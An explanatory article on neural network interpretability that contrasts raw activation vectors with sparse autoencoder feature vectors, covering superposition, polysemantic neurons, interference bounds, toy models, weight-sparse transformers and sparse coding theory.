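# Reading a neural network's activations: the raw activation vector compared with a sparse, overcomplete feature vector

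## What are the two vectors, and what does it mean to read them?

An artificial neural network processes an input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, that later layers use. Researchers examine this vector to learn what information the network has extracted from its input, but a single number in it rarely has a meaning that a person can state. To address this, researchers since 2023 have often converted the activation vector into a much longer list, called a sparse feature vector. Nearly all of its numbers are zero, and they hope that each of the others stands for one recognisable property of the input. Most of this work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots.

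### The activation vector

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. At every layer, it computes an activation vector h of m numbers for each token. m is fixed for a given layer, so a comma and the last word of a proof each get m numbers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a vector called the residual stream runs through each one from the first layer to the last. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream starts as a vector representing the token. Each layer computes an output from weighted sums of the stream's entries and adds it back to the stream. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. Its width m ranges from hundreds in small models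 to tens of thousands in large ones.

Two kinds of layer write to the residual stream: attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each token separately. Inside an MLP layer, the numbers pass through a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector taken after such a nonlinearity. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

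A coordinate of the residual stream is not a neuron in this sense. Rotating the stream's axes, and rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would give the same model with quite different numbers inside. In theory, the stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special standing. Earlier work had shown that in practice they do, and *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, looked for the cause. It tentatively attributes the effect to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales each dimension separately.

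### Features and the linear assumption

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that this definition is loose. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include mixtures like "cat plus car", while counting only properties that people understand would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network found before any chemist did. The paper settles on defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledges that this is slightly circular.

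Work on sparse feature vectors mostly assumes that networks write features linearly. Each feature i has a value f_i, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a feature direction w_i, which is a list of m numbers. The activation vector is the sum of the directions, each scaled by its value:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_n w_n, or in short h = Wf,

where the columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. The number of features, n, is unknown in a trained model. The features themselves can be as complicated as one likes. Whether a text is sarcastic is a very involved function of its words, and the assumption concerns only the last step, from feature values to h.

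There are decent reasons to assume that networks store features linearly. In early word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for single words), subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector near "queen". A neuron in the next layer can also detect a linearly stored feature with one weighted sum, while a feature stored another way would take more steps.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) examines how far this assumption holds. It counts 2 new papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025, many of which take the hypothesis for granted. The survey distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent only some that way. The strong version has counterexamples. For example, transformers arrange the days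 of the week in a circle and numbers for two-digit addition along a spiral. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers. The survey concludes that the claim is only definite when it specifies a model, layer, feature and dataset.

In a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, simple linear classifiers could tell black stones from white in the activations only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained the classifiers to tell "my stone" from "your stone" instead, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The activations already contained the information, but in terms the researchers had not thought to try. So h = Wf is best treated as an approximation that works for many features and fails for some, with a remainder for whatever it misses.

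If the number of features n is larger than the number of dimensions m, the feature directions cannot all be at right angles. A layer can still hold more features than it has dimensions through superposition, which means storing features along overlapping directions from which their values can still be recovered. The overlap causes interference, so a reading along one feature's direction also picks up part of the other features active at that moment. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated properties and monosemantic if it responds to only one.

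### The sparse feature vector

If h is a sum of a few feature directions, one might try to recover those directions and their values. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023) describe this problem in *Decomposing Activations into Features*. A researcher can record as many activation vectors as she likes, but she doesn't know the directions or values that produced them. She can search for a set of directions that lets her rebuild each recorded vector from only a few of them.

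Such a fitted set is a dictionary. Call its directions d₁ to d_N. The sparse feature vector z is the list of N coefficients, mostly zero, that rebuilds the activation vector from them:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_N d_N,

where b is a constant vector. The dictionary is overcomplete when N is larger than m. The part of h that the sum fails to rebuild is the reconstruction error, and the average number of nonzero entries per token goes by the name L0. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors through a wide layer in which few units are active.

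These vectors can be very long. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, whose feature vectors had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were nonzero for a given token, or less than one in 100,000 for the largest SAE. The rebuilt activation vectors accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance of the originals.

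The vectors z and f are not interchangeable, although their equations look much the same. If the linear assumption holds, n, W and f are facts about the model, whereas researchers choose N. Templeton and colleagues chose three values of N for the same layer, and at most one of them can equal n. Careful writers therefore call an entry of z a "latent", which leaves open whether it matches a feature of the model, though Templeton and colleagues, like much of the literature, call it a "feature". The SAE computes z from h alone, so z cannot contain any information about the input that h lacks.

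### Where the sparse form comes from

The idea is older than language models. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, used a learning algorithm to represent natural images with few active elements at a time. The learned elements resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex, each tuned to structure at one place, orientation and scale. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, then studied the case of more elements than effective input dimensions. In the 2010s, natural-language processing researchers converted word embeddings into sparse vectors in a similar way.

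In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave a reason to do this for the inner layers of a network when they showed that small networks trained on artificial data store more features than they have dimensions, as long as each feature is rarely active. The first SAE results on language models followed in 2023, on models far smaller than commercial ones. Lee and colleagues mention a latent in Pythia-70M, a small open model, that responded to words beginning with "w". Templeton and colleagues say they started with a one-layer transformer, eight months before they published on Claude 3 Sonnet.

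### One headline in both forms

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example. It argues that a good representation of the headline should let us learn that the text is about tennis, that it mentions Novak Djokovic and Rafael Nadal, that it concerns a championship match in England, and that the victory was decisive. The table shows how the two vectors might look, using numbers and labels invented for illustration.

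| | Activation vector h | Sparse feature vector z |
|---|---|---|
| Length | m = 4,096 | N = 131,072 |
| First five entries | 0.31, −1.20, 0.07, 0.88, −0.45 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Nonzero entries | nearly all | 40 |
| Some large entries | no. 517: 5.8; no. 2,011: −6.3 | no. 20,518 (tennis): 4.1; no. 88,304 (Novak Djokovic): 3.7; no. 61,977 (decisive victory): 1.9 |

Reading a vector means inferring from its entries which properties the network represents on this input, and how strongly. Each active entry of z can be read separately. For example, entry 20,518 has the value 4.1, so tennis is present at that strength. Entry 517 of h can't be read this way. The labels in brackets are not part of z. An SAE produces only positions and numbers. A person or another language model adds each label after looking at texts on which the latent is active, and the label can be wrong even when the latent is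 a good one.

The contrast is sharpest for the residual stream and may be weaker for MLP neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and they used this finding to build a method for tracing a model's computations.

The sparse vector z is meant to be disentangled, meaning that each feature has its own entry. A more modest goal is to find better axes for h. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features lying along the axes of two neurons. If their values are 3 and 1, then h = (3, 1). Rotating h by 45 degrees gives roughly (1.4, 2.8). Both neurons now respond to both features, but no information is lost, because rotating back restores one entry per feature. Hänni and colleagues note that features can lie off the neuron axes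 like this even when there are fewer features than neurons. But rotating m axes always leaves m entries. If a layer holds more than m features, no choice of axes can give each feature its own entry, so a disentangled description has to be longer than h.

### Three questions about a latent

Suppose latent 20,518 is active on the headline and on nearly every other text about tennis. Someone might draw three conclusions from this, each of which needs its own evidence: that the property "about tennis" can be recovered from the activation vector, that the latent's direction is the model's own direction for tennis, and that the model uses this information to produce its output.

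The standard way to test whether a property can be recovered from activations is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that learns to detect the property from labelled activation vectors. Success on new examples shows that the property can be recovered, but failure is less conclusive because a nonlinear method may still recover it, as Shi and colleagues point out.

To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers must intervene on the activation and watch how the model's behaviour changes. Ablation removes a component of the activation, and steering adds one. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and raising its value pushed Claude 3 Sonnet towards writing about the bridge. A probe cannot provide this kind of evidence. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often treats the formation of a representation as proof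 that later layers rely on it.

It is harder to tell whether the network itself writes a feature along a given direction, and even a perfect probe does not show this. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the vector along which a network writes a feature from the vector along which a probe reads it. In a version of their example with invented numbers, the network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). Reading along the cat direction gives the value of cat plus 0.6 times the value of happy, which is interference. Reading along (1, −0.75) gives the value of cat exactly, because the contribution of happy cancels. But the network does not write cat along that direction, so steering by adding (1, −0.75) to the activation would raise cat by about 1.56 and lower happy by about 0.94.

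Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a finer, six-level scale. The two lowest levels, presence and accessibility, concern recoverability. The third, identification, requires finding the feature directions themselves. The fourth is functional substitution, in which the rebuilt vector replaces h and the model behaves as before. The fifth concerns the causal effects of interventions, and the sixth requires an account that correctly predicts what the model does in cases not used to fit it. A claim can reach one level and miss a lower one. For example, a dictionary's rebuilt vector may replace h without changing the model's behavior, even if the dictionary's directions are not the model's.

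Researchers can check directly whether an SAE finds the true directions in artificial data, because they know which directions they used to build it. Hänni and colleagues describe such a test by Lee Sharkey and co-workers, who mixed random directions into artificial activation vectors and trained an SAE on the result. With well-chosen settings, the true directions had, on average, a near-perfect match in the SAE's dictionary. Results on real models were mixed, and the researchers had no known true directions to compare them with.

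## Why can the raw activation vector not be read entry by entry?

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run many texts or images through the network and look at the inputs on which the neuron's value is highest. Sometimes these inputs share an obvious property, but often they fall into unrelated groups. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps to boats. It also shows a neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If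 that neuron has a high value on some token, we learn that one of these is probably present, but not which.

Polysemantic neurons like these have two main causes. A network may store its features along perpendicular directions that do not line up with the neurons, which a change of axes fixes. It may also store more features than the layer has dimensions, so that the directions overlap whichever axes are used.

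### Misaligned axes

In the two-neuron example with feature values 3 and 1, a 45-degree rotation made both neurons polysemantic but lost no information, and the two feature directions stayed 90 degrees apart. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the feature directions rather than by what individual neurons respond to. The rotated layer has no superposition by their definition. Anyone who knows the directions can read both features without error.

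In some layers, a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which sets the neuron axes apart from other directions. Elhage and colleagues argue that this encourages features to line up with those axes. It does not guarantee that they will, and the residual stream has no such nonlinearity to encourage this alignment.

Features can also end up on the same neuron by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows with theory and experiments that this can happen even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Because a network's initial weights are random, some neurons happen to respond to two unrelated features before training, and training then strengthens both responses. Shi and colleagues note that a training penalty that favours sparse activations, or added noise, can keep both features on the same neuron. If the two features rarely occur in the same input,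 sharing a neuron causes few errors, so training does little to separate them.

A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. To show this, researchers would have to recover that many features from the layer.

### Overlapping directions

When a layer holds more features than dimensions, some feature directions must overlap. The inner product w_i · w_j, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures the overlap between directions w_i and w_j. For directions of length 1, it is 0 if they are perpendicular, 1 if they coincide and −1 if they are opposite.

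Suppose we read the layer along some direction v by taking the inner product of v and h. Because h is the sum of the feature directions scaled by their values, the reading splits into three parts:

v · h = (v · w_i) f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v · w_j) f_j + v · ξ

The first part is the signal we want, from feature i. The second is interference from all the other active features. The letter ξ stands for whatever the linear assumption doesn't capture in h.

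Each entry of h is a reading along one coordinate axis, so every active feature contributes to it unless the feature's direction is exactly perpendicular to that axis. Reading along feature i's own direction w_i is better because the signal is then exactly f_i, but features with overlapping directions still interfere.

There is a limit to how small a network can make these overlaps. If n directions of length 1 share m dimensions, and n is larger than m, then

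Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)² ≥ n(n − m)/m

where the sum counts each pair in both orders. Shi and colleagues derive this from the n-by-n matrix of all the inner products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes) add up to n. At most m of them can be nonzero, because the directions span only m dimensions. If m numbers add up to n, their squares add up to at least n²/m, and this is also the sum of the squares of all entries in the matrix. Subtracting n for the diagonal leaves n(n − m)/m.

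Five directions in a plane must therefore have a total squared overlap of at least 5 × 3 / 2 = 7.5. Five arrows from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners reach this minimum. Each arrow has an overlap of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the two arrows on the far side. The squares of these four overlaps add up to 1.5, which gives a total of 7.5 for the five arrows.

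By a related result, the Welch bound, at least two of the n directions in m dimensions must have an overlap of √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))) or more, ignoring sign. For five directions in a plane, this is 0.61. The largest overlap in the pentagon is 0.81, and no other arrangement of five directions has a smaller one, because among any five lines through one point in a plane, two lie within 36 degrees of each other.

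The overlaps can be much smaller in a language model, whose layers have thousands of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Suppose that a layer with 4,096 dimensions held 131,072 features, or 32 per dimension. The Welch bound would then be about 0.015. The interference in a reading would still depend heavily on how many features were active at once. If all overlaps had about this size and random signs, and 40 features were active at equal strength, the interference would typically be about a tenth of the signal. If all 131,072 features were active, it would be more than five times the signal.

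Better reading directions can reduce interference but cannot always eliminate it. In the "cat" and "happy" example from Garg and colleagues, reading along a direction perpendicular to "happy" cancelled its interference completely. But a reading direction in m dimensions can be perpendicular to at most m − 1 independent directions, so this cannot work for every feature once n is larger than m. Shi and colleagues calculate the error that remains when all features vary independently and equally. Reading five features along the pentagon's own directions gives a total squared error of 7.5 times the variance of one feature. The best possible reading directions reduce this to 3, which is n − m. Ignoring h and always guessing each feature's average would give an error of 5, so reading along the features' own directions is worse here than not reading at all. It removes the error of 5 but adds interference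 of 7.5. Rarer features would not change the comparison, because a linear reading does not filter out interference and both errors shrink in proportion.

### One vector from two sets of features

Overlap can also cause two different sets of feature values to produce the same activation vector. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with a layer that stores three colours in two dimensions, along these directions:

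- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue: (−1/2, −√3/2)

The three arrows are 120 degrees apart, so every pair has an overlap of −1/2, the smallest size that the Welch bound allows for three directions in a plane. The first entry of h is the amount of red minus half the green minus half the blue. The second is about 0.87 times the difference between green and blue, so neither entry corresponds to a single colour.

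A dark red has feature values (1/3, 0, 0), which gives h = (1/3, 0). A medium salmon has values (1, 2/3, 2/3) and gives the same h, because the first entry is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and green and blue cancel in the second. No method can distinguish the two colours using h alone. The three directions add up to zero, so raising all three features by the same amount does not change h.

Knowing something about the input can remove the ambiguity. If at most two of the three features are ever active, and their values are never negative, each vector corresponds to only one colour, so (1/3, 0) must be dark red. However, the layer can then no longer represent salmon or white. Sparse coding methods rely on this kind of knowledge about the input.

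Simpler readings can still give wrong values when two features are active. Suppose we read h along each of the three directions and replace negative results with zero, as ReLU does. If only red is active, with value 1, the readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and ReLU turns them into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If red has value 1 and green has value 0.4, the readings are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so after ReLU red is 0.8 instead of 1 and green is 0 instead of 0.4.

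### Two features on one axis

The kind of readout also affects how much can be read from a layer. Shi and colleagues show this with two features stored in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores the first along +1 and the second along −1, so the activation is h = f₁ − f₂.

A linear readout can only multiply h by a number and add a constant. The best one for f₁ is p + h/2. If the features are rare, its value is about 1/2 when only the first feature is active and about −1/2 when only the second is. It explains half of the variance of f₁, and the best linear readout for f₂ explains half of the variance of f₂. Neither fraction increases as the features become rarer.

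A ReLU readout estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It fails only when both features are active, which happens with probability p², because h is then 0, the same as when neither is active. The readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or 89 per cent when p is 0.1 and 99 per cent when p is 0.01. A linear probe would thus score poorly on a feature that the network's next layer could detect almost without error, because that layer has its own nonlinearity.

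Larger networks can use the same effect to compute with neurons that people find hard to interpret. Black and colleagues imagine one neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both are active, together they can push a "car" neuron in a later layer over its threshold, while the later neurons for the other objects get too little input to activate. The network can therefore detect the car wheel, but a person looking at either neuron alone can't tell which of its three objects is present.

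### Why a better set of axes is not enough

Statisticians have long had methods for finding more informative axes. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the vectors' values are statistically independent. ICA can undo the 45-degree turn in the two-neuron layer without being given the angle, if the two features are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed.

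In their standard forms, both methods return at most m directions for a layer with m dimensions. If the layer holds more than m features, they must omit or blend some of them. PCA also returns an arbitrary set of perpendicular axes when h varies equally in every direction. In the three-colour example, this happens if red, green and blue vary independently and by the same amount. The same is true of any set of directions that reaches the minimum total squared overlap, including the pentagon.

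PCA may still work on a narrow range of inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained a small model to store two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, where the features within a set always occurred together. The model gave the ten features of each set nearly perpendicular directions, so the overlap was almost entirely between the sets. On inputs that involve only one set, little overlap would interfere with PCA. But running PCA on such inputs would not produce a list of features for the whole layer.

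### Why training produces overlap

Elhage and colleagues built toy models to find out when a network starts to overlap its features. Each input is a list of n artificial feature values. A value is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wf, and rebuilds it as

f′ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Here Wᵀ, the transpose of W, reads h along each feature's own direction, and b is a list of constants called biases. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the loss

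L = Σ_f Σ_i I_i (f_i − f′_i)²

where the first sum runs over the training inputs. I_i is the importance of feature i, which sets how much an error on that feature costs. In a language model, an important feature would be one that improves predictions a great deal.

With five features of different importance and only two dimensions, the number of features the model represents depends on how sparse they are. When the features are always active, the model gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it keeps four features, as two pairs of opposite directions, and drops the least important. At 90 per cent, it keeps all five and arranges them in a pentagon. A version of the model without the ReLU never overlaps its features. At any sparsity, it keeps only as many features as it has dimensions, choosing the most important ones, much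 as PCA would.

The loss explains this difference. For the model without ReLU, it is roughly

Σ_i I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_i · w_j)²

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and it is zero when every direction has length 1. The second sum is the loss from interference. Without ReLU, once all the dimensions are in use, adding a feature never reduces the first sum by more than it increases the second.

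ReLU removes much of the interference between features. Suppose that only feature i is active, with value 1. The error this causes on another feature j is I_j ReLU(w_i · w_j + b_j)². If the overlap w_i · w_j is negative, ReLU turns it into zero. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive overlaps, although it shrinks the values of features that are present. The remaining interference is mostly between features that are active together, which happens less often as features become rarer.

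In the two-feature example, storing only f₁ and always guessing 0 for f₂ gives an expected squared error of p. Storing both features on one axis and reading them with ReLU gives an error of 2p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.01, sharing the axis cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

To test how a feature's importance affects whether a model stores it, Elhage and colleagues trained many models with two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the share of inputs on which each feature is active from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. Each model stored only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. The best solution switched abruptly between these three, which they compare to a phase change in physics.

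Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out the best allocation mathematically in a different toy model. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where the sum includes i itself. This is the fraction of a dimension that the feature gets. It is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, and 2/5 for each corner of the pentagon. The capacities add up to at most m, so features compete for them. The most important features get a whole dimension each, the least important get nothing, and some of those in between may share.

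In their model, sharing helps only if the features have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It is high for features that are usually near zero and occasionally large. For example, a feature that is active with probability p, when it is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and is otherwise 0 has a kurtosis of 1/p, which exceeds 3 when the feature is active on less than a third of inputs.

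Which features share a dimension also depends on which ones occur together. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions. Features that always occurred together took perpendicular directions if there was room, and if there wasn't, the model could merge two of them into one direction that represented their sum. This may help explain why polysemantic neurons so often combine unrelated things, such as Korean text and HTTP requests, which rarely occur together.

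As Elhage and colleagues say, it is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Their models only reconstruct inputs made of known features, and they suspect that the geometric shapes result at least partly from this setup. The model of Scherlis and colleagues supports that suspicion, because it tends to produce one large group of overlapping features where the ReLU model forms several small shapes. The trade-off, in which some features are kept, some shared and some dropped, appears in both models and seems more likely than the shapes to generalise.

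### Can a network be trained to be readable?

If training produces overlap, perhaps researchers could change the training so that the neurons are readable from the start. Early results on toy models were encouraging. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) randomly compressed 512 artificial features into 64 dimensions and trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover them. Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In one network, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five more had two.

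These neurons had moderately negative biases, and starting training with negative biases reliably led to readable networks on this task. However, the networks needed somewhat more neurons than features to give every feature its own neuron, and a language model may represent far too many features for that to be practical. When Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce computation by making the larger networks sparse, the loss rose considerably.

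Bricken and colleagues tried to train language models whose neurons are rarely active, including models in which only one neuron can be active at a time. That limit rules out superposition, yet individual neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they consider a model with one neuron that is either on or off. The input has exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token.

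If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts the token perfectly in a quarter of cases and has to guess among three tokens in the rest. Its average cross-entropy loss, the penalty language models are trained to reduce, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and turns on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but its average loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

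The example depends on having fewer neurons than features, which is probably true of most language models. Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes could not make a language model fully monosemantic, and instead trained sparse autoencoders on an ordinary model's activations.

Later work has put sparsity in the network's architecture. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each input to only a few of them. Many large language models use this design. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) built toy versions with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The model without separate experts stored the most features per dimension, and the number fell as they divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 and then 20 experts, because features that go to different experts cannot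 interfere with each other.

The ordinary model's reconstruction loss was roughly 0.03 to 0.08 lower, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the models with more experts as more monosemantic, but they use the word to mean less overlap. They did not try to align features with neurons, so the features inside an expert could still point away from its axes.

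Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and made the connections between neurons sparse by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them.

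They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average value. In the sparse models, these parts had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

On the quotation mark task, the raw entries are readable. One neuron is positive on either kind of opening mark, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. The second neuron puts two features on one axis, which is harmless here because no mark can be both single and double. An attention layer then uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

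In another task, one coordinate of the residual stream holds the nesting depth of a list, which the model calculates by averaging over the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would therefore dilute the average and cause the model to output the wrong closing bracket. Their prediction was correct, and the same kind of input also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

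These readable sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Some overlap also remains. In the more complex tasks, concepts still spread over several neurons that also do other things, and some neurons that look monosemantic on one task respond to more than one property on the full training data. This may be because a small amount of superposition is useful to a model, or because these models, though thousands of dimensions wide, are still too narrow.

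*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these transformers can be explained individually. This was not true of the dense models used for comparison, which included Pythia-70M.

To interpret models that already exist, Gao and colleagues tried training a weight-sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that convert the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues point out that each bridge amounts to a sparse autoencoder whose latents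 are the sparse model's own activations. The dense model's activation vector still has to be converted into a sparser one before anyone can read it.

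## How does a sparse code separate features that overlap?

Suppose first that we know a layer's feature directions and need to find only the feature values on a given input. Each entry of the activation vector gives one equation. A layer with 4,096 dimensions and 131,072 features gives 4,096 equations for 131,072 unknowns, so infinitely many lists of values, called codes, fit the same vector. Sparse coding assumes that only a few features are active on any one input, so it looks for a code with few nonzero entries.

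### Picking one code out of many

Take the three colour directions again, 120 degrees apart in a plane. Let red have the value 1, green 0.5 and blue 0. The activation vector is

h = 1 · (1, 0) + 0.5 · (−1/2, √3/2) = (0.75, 0.433).

As before, adding the same number t to all three values leaves h unchanged, so every code that reproduces h has the form (1 + t, 0.5 + t, t). Three of these codes have at most two active entries: (1, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, −1). Only the first has no negative values, so a search for a nonnegative code with at most two active entries returns the original values exactly.

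The search finds the right answer here only because feature values can't be negative. If they could be, three candidates would be equally sparse, and the usual tie-breaker, the smallest sum of absolute values, would pick the wrong one, (0.5, 0, −0.5).

A single pass of ReLU(Wᵀh) does worse than the search. The readings of h along the three directions are 0.75, 0 and −0.75, so the result is (0.75, 0, 0). Green disappears because the interference from red, −0.5, cancels green's own value of 0.5.

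A solver avoids this by taking readings repeatedly. Matching pursuit, for example, starts with the direction that has the largest reading, which is red at 0.75. It subtracts 0.75 times the red direction from h, leaving (0, 0.433). With most of red's interference gone, the reading for green is now 0.375. The solver subtracts 0.375 times the green direction, then takes readings of the remainder and repeats the process. The running total for red goes from 0.75 to 0.94 to 0.98, approaching 1, and the total for green goes from 0.375 to 0.47 to 0.49, approaching 0.5. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the chosen values after each pick and gets the exact answer after two picks.

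A real layer has too many possible sets of active features to try them all, since there are more than 10¹⁵⁰ ways to choose 40 features from 131,072. Basis pursuit instead finds the code with the smallest L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, among all codes that fit the activation vector. This is a convex problem, which computers can solve efficiently, and under certain conditions its solution is also the sparsest code.

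No solver helps if the input is less sparse than assumed. If all three colours have the value 1, h is (0, 0), the same as when none is active, and Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can tell these cases apart. Milder violations are harder to notice. The values (1, 0.5, 0.2) give the same h as (0.8, 0.3, 0), so the search returns the second code, which rebuilds h perfectly even though all three of its values are wrong.

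### When the sparse code is unique

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general conditions under which a sparse code is unique. Suppose two different codes, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same activation vector. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, and W maps it to zero. This cannot happen if no combination of 2k or fewer directions, with nonzero weights, adds up to zero, so in that case the sparse code is unique.

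The colour directions meet this condition only for k = 1, because three of them add up to zero. Banning negative values makes the code unique for two active colours as well.

Uniqueness alone does not guarantee that an efficient solver finds the code, or that a little noise leaves it roughly intact. The standard condition for both is the restricted isometry property. A dictionary W has it at order s, with constant δ, if

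(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Wz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

for every z with at most s nonzero entries. In other words, W nearly preserves the length of sparse vectors. With s = 2k and a small enough δ, two different k-sparse codes always land a good distance apart. Random directions have this property with high probability once the layer is wide enough, but nobody has shown that the feature directions of a trained language model do.

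### How wide the layer has to be

The width a layer needs depends on how many features are active at once and on how the reader decodes them. The table shows approximately how this width grows when k of n features are active, leaving out constant factors.

| Readout | Width | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | k² log n | Every feature to within a fixed error, for every set of k features |
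| One linear map, random directions | k log n | The same accuracy with high probability, for a set chosen independently of the directions |
| Sparse optimisation | k log(n/k) | Exact values for every set of k features, if W has the restricted isometry property |

Garg and colleagues derived the first row. In the worst case, the errors that all k active features add to a reading have the same sign, so keeping the total error below ε requires each overlap to be smaller than about ε/k. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so m must be about k²/ε². A further factor of log n is needed to keep the overlap small enough for every pair of features.

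Garg and colleagues also proved that no other linear readout can do much better. Even with separately chosen writing and reading directions, the width must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(n/k), provided the permitted error is not extremely small.

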